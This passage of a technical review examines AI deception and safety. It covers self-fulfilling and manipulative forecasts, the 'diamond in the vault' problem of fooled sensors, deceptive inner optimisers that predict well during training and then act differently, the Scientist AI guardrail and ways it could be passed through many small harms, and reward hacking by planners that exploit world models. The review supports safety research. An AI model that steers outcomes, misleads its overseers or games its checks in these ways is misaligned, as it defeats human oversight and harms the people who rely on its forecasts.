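Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception more broadly, as any output that systematically induces false beliefs. This would include the model that had seen too few wet glasses. Their narrower category, strategic deception, requires evidence that a model has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects outputs on that basis. They explain that when outputs alone can't distinguish strategic deception from other cases, researchers could change the incentive and see whether the output changes, read the model's intermediate reasoning, or probe its internal states for a difference between what it represents as true and what it outputs.

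### When a forecast changes the outcome

The no-motive argument assumes that a prediction doesn't influence the outcome it is about. Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes this too, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states it explicitly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative" for predictions that do influence their outcomes. People act on many forecasts of prices, crime and disease, so those forecasts can be performative. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) extends this to all predictions about people, but a forecast that nobody acts on doesn't influence its outcome.

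Consider a town with one bank. If a trusted model announces a 95% chance of a bank run, worried depositors withdraw their money and a run happens 95% of the time. If it announces a 20% chance, most people stay calm and a run happens 20% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated. When an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is also $p$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

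This gives an error of 0.0475 for the forecast of a run and 0.16 for the forecast of calm. A developer who deployed two models, then kept the one with the lower error, would tend to keep the one that causes bank runs.

The 95% forecast isn't deceptive, because what it leads people to believe is true. But the developer's procedure still selected it for its effect on the town. Accuracy alone didn't determine which of the two forecasts to give, and selecting for realised accuracy favoured the one with the more predictable outcome.

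The same kind of selection can also favour false forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after its own announcement, and they use this as their standard of honesty. In their version of the bank example, announcing a probability $p$ produces a run with probability

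$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. If the model announces 100%, the formula puts the probability of a run at 94.6%, and the expected error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. The best-scoring forecast is overconfident, and it scores well because people believe it and act on it. If training selected it for that reason, it would be deceptive under the definition above, even though training rewarded only accuracy.

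Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. When the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. The rule must penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than mistakes at others. No scoring rule achieves this for questions with three or more outcomes, and predicting a video involves vastly more than three. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*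 (Chan, 2022) also finds that ordinary proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, but describes a simple class of rules that does deter it in a model with audits.

The incentive comes from adjusting the forecast and its effects together. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it disappears if each round of training treats the observed outcomes as fixed. In their bank example, suppose a developer starts with a 50% forecast of a run, observes runs 47.6% of the time, retrains the model to predict 47.6%, and repeats the process. The forecast drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, it drifts up to 90%. Perdomo and colleagues call such resting points performatively stable. The model is honest at both points, and training did not select the run for being easy to predict. But a run is still likely when the forecast settles at 90%, and whether it settles there depends on where it started.

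World models trained on old recordings are a simpler case, because no prediction can change a recording. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that training on them neither rewards nor penalises a model for exploiting its influence, so what it does once people start acting on its predictions depends on how it generalises. They note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", and worry that a capable model might search for a self-consistent forecast and prefer stable worlds.

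Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" imagines a similar case. As *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises it, a company builds a system to maximise accuracy, and the system ends up making self-fulfilling prophecies and pushing the world toward predictability. The story and the bank arithmetic show that a predictor can become more accurate by interfering with what it predicts, but they are not evidence that a model trained only on recordings would try to do so.

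### Predictions that a planner acts on

Most of what a robot's world model predicts cannot react to a forecast. Once the robot has committed to a grasp on a mug, for example, the forecast has no further effect on the mug. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* makes the related point that the laws of physics predict future states without preferring any of them.

The forecast does affect which grasp the robot chooses, though, and only the chosen grasp gets tested. Suppose grasp A succeeds 60% of the time and grasp C 5% of the time. If the model forecasts both rates correctly, the robot uses A, and the expected squared error of the tested forecast is 0.24. If the model instead forecasts 0% for A and 5% for C, the robot uses C, and the expected error is 0.0475. The robot then drops nearly every mug, and because it never tries A, nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

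*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this problem to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved an impossibility result for choosing the best action from such conditional forecasts. One known remedy is to give every available action some chance of being carried out, so that every forecast might be tested. This is tolerable only when none of the actions would do serious harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes having several predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

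How much this matters for actual world models depends on the training procedure. Ordinary retraining on the robot's experience doesn't reward the trick, because each update takes the recorded action as given and trains the model only to predict what followed. But a developer rewards it by deploying several models and keeping the one with the lowest error in use.

### Answers written as if nobody will read them

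In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a subsystem that occasionally triggers an "erasure event", in which the answer stays hidden from the users. The designers score the oracle only on those occasions, by comparing the hidden answer with what happened. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody has read the answers that count towards it.

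Suppose the town's bank would have a run 30% of the time if nobody published a forecast. A model scored on what would happen in that case does best by answering 30%, and it has no reason to prefer either a run or calm. This is useful for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. But a depositor might want to know the probability of a run once the bank's customers have read the forecast, which could be higher or lower than 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed an oracle that limits how much information each answer can carry. This restricts manipulation, but it also restricts everything else the answer could say.

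Hubinger and colleagues considered a similar arrangement for large predictive models, in which people commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain value. They were mostly pessimistic about it. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a prediction conditioned on their ignoring it might describe a world where something strange had happened, such as another AI system taking control. The model's answer also has consequences, even when nobody reads it, if other predictors forecast that answer and people act on their forecasts.

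### The diamond in the vault

A completely accurate prediction can still mislead. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. As Hubinger and colleagues retell it, a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, so the footage looks as if the diamond had never moved.

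Let $s$ be the actual state of the vault and $g(s)$ the footage it produces. Training compares predicted footage with real footage, so if $g(s_1) = g(s_2)$, the loss is the same whether the model infers the right state or the wrong one. Suppose a planner uses the model to choose between two plans for protecting the diamond (the probabilities are invented). Plan 1 is to lock the door, which gives a 90% chance that the diamond stays and a 90% chance that the footage shows it. Plan 2 is to admit a technician who will steal the diamond and install the screen, which gives a 99% chance that the footage shows a diamond. A planner that can only score footage chooses plan 2, even though all the model's forecasts are correct.

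The predictor hasn't deceived anyone in this example, because training selected its output for matching the camera. The planner, however, searched for reassuring footage, and the search favoured a plan whose footage was falsely reassuring. This comes close to deception by planning, although neither component needs to represent what a human believes.

The model may well contain the missing information. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor of camera footage has to model much of the world outside the camera's view, because anything there might later affect the footage. But users can only ask about what a camera would show, so they cannot ask the model to assume that there is a diamond, only that the footage contains one.

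Adding an output that answers "is the diamond there?" doesn't obviously solve this. If people label the training examples by watching the footage, an output that reports what a person would conclude fits the labels as well as one that reports the truth. Adding more sensors helps, but a thorough enough search may find a plan that fools all of them. Common tests of deception wouldn't reveal this kind of failure either. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for language models and found that all of them test for false statements, but only 18% test for leaving out relevant information.

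### Agents inside the predictor

This report has so far assumed that the model is the predictor its developers intended, but its training loss can't guarantee that. Hubinger and colleagues list things a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. The deceptive agent could predict well throughout training to stay in use, then behave differently later. Researchers use the term "inner optimiser" for a planning process like this, which has its own objective that training produced by accident.

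Hubinger and colleagues think a model trained only to predict is relatively unlikely to be deceptive, mainly because prediction is a simple objective and so training is more likely to instil it than a more complicated one. They call this the easiest problem of its type that they know of, but that compares it with the alternatives and doesn't estimate the risk. Their argument also applies to the first stage of training, and later preference tuning can add incentives that pure prediction lacks.

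They also assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible instead of choosing early predictions that make later ones easier. This matters for rollouts, where a world model's early predictions become input for its later ones. A non-myopic model could predict that a crowd leaves a street, because later frames of an empty street are easier to predict. Training against a recording doesn't reward this, since the real crowd is still there in the next frame, but training might reward it if a judge scores the model's own rollouts for consistency.

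Even a perfectly faithful predictor can output deception when it predicts a deceiver. For example, a simulated fraudster makes a fraudulent offer, and anyone who believes it is misled as the fraudster planned. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the case where the simulated deceiver is an AI. If a user asks a model to predict research that no human could have produced, the most likely author is an AI system, possibly a malign one, and the model will predict what that system would write. One of their suggestions is to ask only for work that people could plausibly do.

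### How the Scientist AI predictor works

Bengio and colleagues designed their predictor with all of these problems in mind. Their design records most text as "someone claimed x" and treats only measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs as facts. The predictor then treats whether each claim is true as an unknown. If someone writes on a website that a supplement cures anxiety, the model must include "the supplement cures anxiety" among the hidden variables that could explain why they wrote it.

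Here is how that works with invented numbers. Suppose the predictor initially gives the supplement a 10% chance of working. Its sellers would publish ten enthusiastic pages with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.8 if it didn't. After the predictor sees the pages, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11.$$

A model that imitates text would learn to repeat the sellers' claim. The Bayesian predictor learns mostly that the supplement has sellers.

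This number is a posterior, the probability after taking the data into account, which is what the training is meant to produce. Consequence-invariant training ignores the effects of using a prediction, so it rules out reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by their error after deployment, which is how the developer in the bank example ended up with bank runs. Observations made after deployment may be used in a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

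The formal version of this requirement is a symmetry condition. If a rearrangement of possible futures leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers before and after it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so a predictor could steer the number anywhere while remaining perfectly calibrated. Under the symmetry requirement, any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5, so the predictor cannot steer toward +5 alone. It can still steer toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and the difficulty of testing the requirement from the outside.

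The system handles forecasts that affect their own outcomes separately. The predictor learns to answer questions about what would happen if the system announced a given forecast $q$, and the system looks for a value of $q$ that would remain correct after the announcement. In the bank example, both 95% and 20% qualify. The scaffold, which is ordinary, human-readable program code around the predictor, then chooses a forecast, and therefore an outcome, by explicit and audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm.

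The scaffold also contains the guardrail, which compares the log-odds of a specified harmful event $H$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the release of an answer. If releasing the answer increases the log-odds by at least a threshold, the system withholds it. Suppose $H$ is the bank run, which has a 30% chance of happening if the system gives no answer, and the threshold is 1. Announcing 95% would raise the log-odds from −0.85 to 2.94, an increase of 3.79, so the guardrail blocks it. Announcing 20% would lower the log-odds, so the guardrail allows it.

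### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail's estimates of harm come from the same kind of predictor that it is supposed to check, and a predictor that consistently underestimates harm would let dangerous answers through. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

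$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting predictors into narrow bands with about the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at first, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

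The proof is short. The probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the loss bands of the share of dangerous predictors in each band. That share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its starting value, and no starting value exceeds $R_{\text{shell}}$, so the probability is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. This bound is low if both factors are small, which the paper argues but does not prove for any real system.

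The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

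The weak point of this argument is its assumption that mistakes are independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one wrong generalisation, such as "gradual influence is harmless", could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The share of predictors with that misconception might be small, but there is no reason to expect it to be anywhere near $10^{-20000}$. The paper acknowledges a more general form of this problem in an appendix, where harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary widely with little change in its loss. As a partial defence, the design requires questions about harm to make up a minimum share of training, so that consistently underestimating harm raises the loss.

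The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training provides no signal that favors dangerous predictors. This removes the most obvious way training could produce them, but accidental correlations remain possible. For example, the internal machinery that makes a network good at forecasting schemers may also make it easier for the network to scheme. Bengio and colleagues concede that neither factor can be computed in practice. Researchers could refute the assumption that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

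The safety case also assumes that the ideal predictor is safe behind its guardrail, which the theorem does not establish. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so with a threshold of 1 it would pass twenty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5. If those effects added up, a harm with a probability of one in 10,000 would become about 69% likely. The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. Under that result, with enough computation the predictor approaches the ideal one and becomes as safe. This covers the end of training but not the imperfect predictors before it, and any predictor available in practice will be imperfect.

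The paper excludes honest mistakes, misuse, malicious inputs, priors or datasets that someone has engineered to cause harm, agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that interact. It measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. It gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

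The paper claims only partial progress on ELK. A user of this predictor could ask about the statement "the diamond is in the vault" rather than about footage. The answer is useful only if the predictor interprets the statement as people do. The paper assumes it does, because one consistent meaning should explain the data best. Knowledge that the network can't express in words may stay hidden. In the summary of a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes the stronger claim that the predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper supports a weaker claim, that confident answers the posterior doesn't justify become rare as computation increases.

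Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that critics also expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and think it might arrive too late, given how quickly other systems are advancing. An older objection was that customers want agents, and Bengio now believes the honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent. If so, the agent would need its own safety argument, because the theorem covers only the predictor.

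### From statements to trajectories

The Scientist AI predictor assigns probabilities to statements rather than generating video or simulating a robot's next ten seconds. In principle, a long enough list of statements could describe a video, and Bengio and colleagues similarly sketch how to recover ordinary next-word prediction from statements. But extending the safety argument to a world model would take considerably more than this.

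The training data would need the same separation of claims from facts. A recording from a robot's own camera is close to a direct measurement. A film scene, an edited clip or a generated video is closer to a claim, so the dataset would have to record it as "this account posted a video in which a car lands safely after a jump". That requires a reliable record of where each video came from and whether a model generated it.

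A statement predictor can output a 30% chance that a mug will slip. A single rollout from a trajectory model shows either a slip or a firm grip, and a viewer who takes it for the forecast will be misled even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. An honest trajectory model would have to report how often each result occurs across many rollouts. It would also need to answer questions about things outside the picture, or the problem of the vault would remain.

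Consequence-invariance would forbid some common engineering choices. It allows training a video model on recordings, but not tuning the model to please human raters. It also rules out training policies in five versions of a world model, running them on real robots, and keeping the version whose policies did best. This is a natural way to achieve decision match, where the model's ranking of policies matches their real-world performance. A developer could get some of the benefit by testing every version on the same set of prerecorded trials instead. A planner can also exploit a model's errors even if the model had no incentive to make them.

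The guardrail relies on silence being a safe default. This is plausible for a system that answers questions, but a robot carrying hot oil would need a fallback policy, separately shown to be safe, for when predictions stop. A planner may also use thousands of rollouts for one decision, so small risks would add up to a bigger problem than they do with written answers.

The largest obstacle is that the theorem covers only harms that require many coordinated mistakes, since those should be rare by chance. A driving model can cause a death by failing to predict one pedestrian, and predictors that make one such mistake are not rare.

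## Proofs about policies chosen inside an imperfect model

A world model with no aims can still cause a bad policy to be chosen. Optimising a policy inside the model selects for high predicted value, whether that value is high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it.

Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 policies that all succeed exactly half the time. The model's estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points, so the model isn't biased for or against any policy. But the highest estimate, which the engineer uses to pick a policy, will be about 66% on average. With only ten policies it would be about 58%. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Here the policies are equally good, so the engineer only overestimates how often the chosen one will succeed. When policies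 differ in quality, a bad one can get the highest estimate because of its error.

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in planners for self-driving cars and explains why it is hard to avoid. Logs of competent driving contain few mistakes. A planner that keeps to what the logs cover can hardly drive better than the people in them, but one that tries something new relies on the model's least reliable predictions.

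High average accuracy offers little protection. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a model can be right 99% of the time and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest gap between predicted and real value amounts to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where the reward at each step measures the model's error there. The algorithms that find good policies can therefore also find a model's worst mistakes. Their remedy is a game in which one player looks for policies that expose the largest gap and the other corrects the model. On continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

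### When two models are exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines the problem. The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many reachable states and at least two actions. A transition model $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state after each action. The value $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ is again the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, here under $\mathcal{T}$ and with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Reality and the world model have different transition models but the same rewards, starting states and discount factor.

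Two transition models $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

A pair of models can never be exploitable if both rank all policies in the same order, which the paper calls equivalence, or if one model is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The theorems address whether any other pair can be unexploitable.

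A small model error can reverse the ranking of two policies, as this example adapted from the paper shows. A robot earns one point per step for as long as it holds a mug, and it can use its left or right hand. In reality, the left hand never slips, the right hand slips 1% of the time at each step, and a dropped mug stays on the floor. The world model swaps the two hands' slip probabilities, so each is off by one percentage point. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, using the left hand is worth 100 points in reality and using the right is worth about 50. These values are swapped in the model, so a robot that optimises in the model chooses the right hand and earns about half of what it could have.

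### Large sets of policies

The first result is that every pair of transition models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable on the set of all non-stationary policies. A non-stationary policy's rule for choosing actions can change over time.

The proof borrows an argument from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a pair of models is not exploitable. Then some policy is best in both models and some policy is worst in both. A robot can mix these two by tossing a biased coin at the start and following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture rises linearly in both models, so in each model every other policy has the same value as some mixture. Say a policy matches the 30% mixture in reality and the 70% mixture in the world model. The 50% mixture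 is then better than that policy in reality and worse in the world model, which is an inversion. To avoid inversions, every policy must match the same mixture in both models, which makes the models equivalent.

The robot has to remember how the coin landed. In a hallway, a robot that tosses a coin once walks to one end, while a robot that tosses it at every step moves back and forth around the middle. Skalse and colleagues allow this memory, because their non-stationary policies can depend on the whole history. The 2026 paper's definition lets the rule depend only on the current state and the time step, which is not quite enough for the argument as it stands. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it can't use the earlier toss either.

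Stationary policies therefore need a different proof, which the paper's main theorem provides. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set. On every such set, each pair of transition models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable.

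The idea is to look at small changes to a policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moving one percentage point of probability toward firm grips adds 3 units of value in reality, and moving one point toward fast lifts adds 1. In the model, each change adds 2. Both changes therefore help in reality and in the model. But a policy that moves one point toward firm grips and two points away from fast lifts gains 1 unit in reality and loses 2 in the model. A difference between reality and the model in the relative value of two improvements is enough to produce an inversion.

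Such an inversion exists wherever the two models differ in their direction of steepest improvement. The remaining case is that the directions coincide at every policy in the open subset. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and a relationship between such functions that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere. The directions must therefore coincide across the entire policy space. The paper derives from this that the models rank all policies alike, which makes them equivalent.

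Many natural restrictions on the set of policies leave an open subset. The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies within some fixed margin of the best value, however small. It also applies to policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state. A blog post about the 2022 work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds a third example, policies that stay sufficiently close to a given base policy. The post is about rewards, but its condition on the set of policies is the same.

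### Finite sets and faulty rewards

Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. In their example, an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the second result. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers.

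The second reward is a simplification that is safe to optimise, and Skalse and colleagues proved that safe rewards always exist when the set of policies is finite. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that treats some policies as equal but reverses the order of none. The 2026 paper found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on a single line. If they do, all the policies become tied at once and the reward is trivial.

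A counterexample in the paper shows that transition models have no such guarantee. The robot starts in one of two states with equal probability. One action earns a point only in the first state, and the other only in the second. Policy A always takes the action that earns a point, policy B never does, and policy C always takes the action that earns a point in the first state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth 10 and B is worth 0 whatever the transitions are. C is worth between 0.5 and 9.5, because it starts in each state half the time. The ranking is therefore A, C, B under every transition model, so no pair of models is safe without being equivalent.

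No world model, however bad, can mislead anyone about these three policies, so the counterexample is not a case of exploitation in a finite set. It shows that safe simplifications do not always exist, and the paper leaves open which finite sets allow them. For a designer, finite sets are still much better than large ones. An imperfect model can rank a whole list of policies correctly if no two are tied and its errors are smaller than half the smallest gap between two policies' values.

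The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. If the world model ranks two policies wrongly, one can keep the real transitions and construct a faulty reward function that gives more reward to whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. This reward function then ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the world model did.

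The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives reward for pressing a red button and another for pressing a blue one, whatever happens afterwards. "Always red" scores higher than "always blue" under the first and lower under the second, so the pair is hackable. But a world model's errors about transitions can change how policies rank only if they concern consequences that affect reward. Here the reward for pressing a button doesn't depend on what follows, so no such error can change either ranking.

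### How error grows with the horizon

Inversions exist almost everywhere, then, but many could be tiny. The standard tool for limiting their size is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then for every policy and every starting state,

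$$|V - \hat V| \leq \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the real value and $\hat V$ the value in the model. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Errors in reward count in proportion to the horizon, and errors in transitions count in proportion to its square.

Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the damage, because the usual proof lets the model misplace more probability at every step without limit, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At each step at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives, so at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. If the chance of an error is 1% per step, the two distributions can differ by up to 9.6% after 10 steps and 63.4% after 100. Adding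 up the steps, and writing $h$ for the effective horizon, gives

$$|V - \hat V| \leq h\left(1 - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1 + (h-1)\,\epsilon_T/2}\right).$$

This bound is tight, meaning that some pair of models reaches it exactly, as in the mug example. With perfect rewards, a 1% error and an effective horizon of 10, the original lemma allows a value error of 0.90 out of a possible 10, and the tight version allows 0.83. At a horizon of 100, the original allows 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing, while the tight version allows 49.7.

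These figures concern a single policy run in both reality and the model. A policy optimised in the model can fall short of the policy that is best in reality by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one optimised in it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the simulation lemma to policies that use their whole history.

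*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to define a safe horizon. It calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both. For this to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must exceed $\varepsilon$. If the tight bound is no larger than $\varepsilon$, that is impossible. Let $\delta = \epsilon_T/2$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, no set of policies contains an inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ as long as

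$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \leq H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For an error of 1% and a tolerance of one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Lengthening it about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires an error a hundred times smaller, 0.01%. The paper's rule of thumb is that planning is safe while the effective horizon is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Under this rule, a one-point inversion is equally serious at every horizon. If the designer instead tolerates an inversion worth 10% of the highest possible value, the tight bound gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps at 1% error and 112 steps at 0.1%, so the required accuracy grows only in proportion to the horizon.

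The difficulty in practice is that $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions. If the model gets one action completely wrong, $\delta$ equals 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, even if no sensible policy would take that action. Total variation also ignores distance. If the mug really moves ten centimetres and the model always predicts one millimetre more, the two distributions don't overlap and $\delta$ is again 1.

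### Errors in dynamics and errors in reward

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure error by distance instead. They study policies that train on rollouts from a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state, with scores from a learned reward model. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest distance between the predicted and true next state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ the largest error in the predicted reward. They prove that the real and imagined returns of a policy differ by at most

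$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma\, c\, L_r}{1-\gamma g}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \quad \text{where } c = 1+L_\pi \text{ and } g = c\,L_f.$$

The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. The proof compares a real and an imagined trajectory that start in the same state. At each step, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most $g$, and the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.8$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.2$, the multiplier is 10 for reward error and about 79 for dynamics error.

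The result requires deterministic dynamics and $\gamma g < 1$, which means small differences mustn't grow as fast as the discount shrinks them. In this example, the condition fails if $L_f$ is 1 instead of 0.8. Grasping is a hard case because a millimetre's difference can determine whether a finger catches the handle. Even when the condition holds, the bound is usually very loose. Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 small problems and it held on all of them, but the median bound was about 65 times the actual error.

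They also separate two kinds of reward error for REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts a policy in the direction that raised its reward. If the noise in each reward is independent and averages zero, the expected adjustment stays correct, and the extra noise in the adjustment shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. More rollouts don't reduce a systematic bias, so if the reward model always gives fast lifts an extra point, they train the robot more reliably to lift fast. This result assumes that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, so it doesn't cover reward errors combined with errors in the dynamics.

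Dynamics may also be harder to learn. In one synthetic environment, ten times more data cut the reward model's squared error by about 89% and the dynamics model's by about 22%. Timor and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward being a single number while the next state has many dimensions. The exact ratio depends on their setup.

### Size, search and restricted policies

None of the inevitability theorems gives a minimum size for an inversion. The 2026 paper compares bounds with actual inversions in a three-state problem where values can't exceed 10. For two exploitable pairs of models, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, while the safe-horizon theorem could rule out only inversions above 8.79 and 8.52. Those models were badly wrong, with $\delta$ at 0.81 and 0.64, but the largest inversion for the first pair was still small.

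An inversion also does no harm unless an optimiser finds it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies that are excellent in reality but score badly on the proxy, which training is unlikely to find. They suggest weighting each inversion by the chance that training encounters it, but nobody can calculate that chance for a large neural network, so the evidence has to come from experiments that compare predicted and real returns. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimisation that produces a policy worse in reality than the base policy the designer started with. Applied to world models, this definition would ignore most small inversions and count the ones that leave the user worse off than before.

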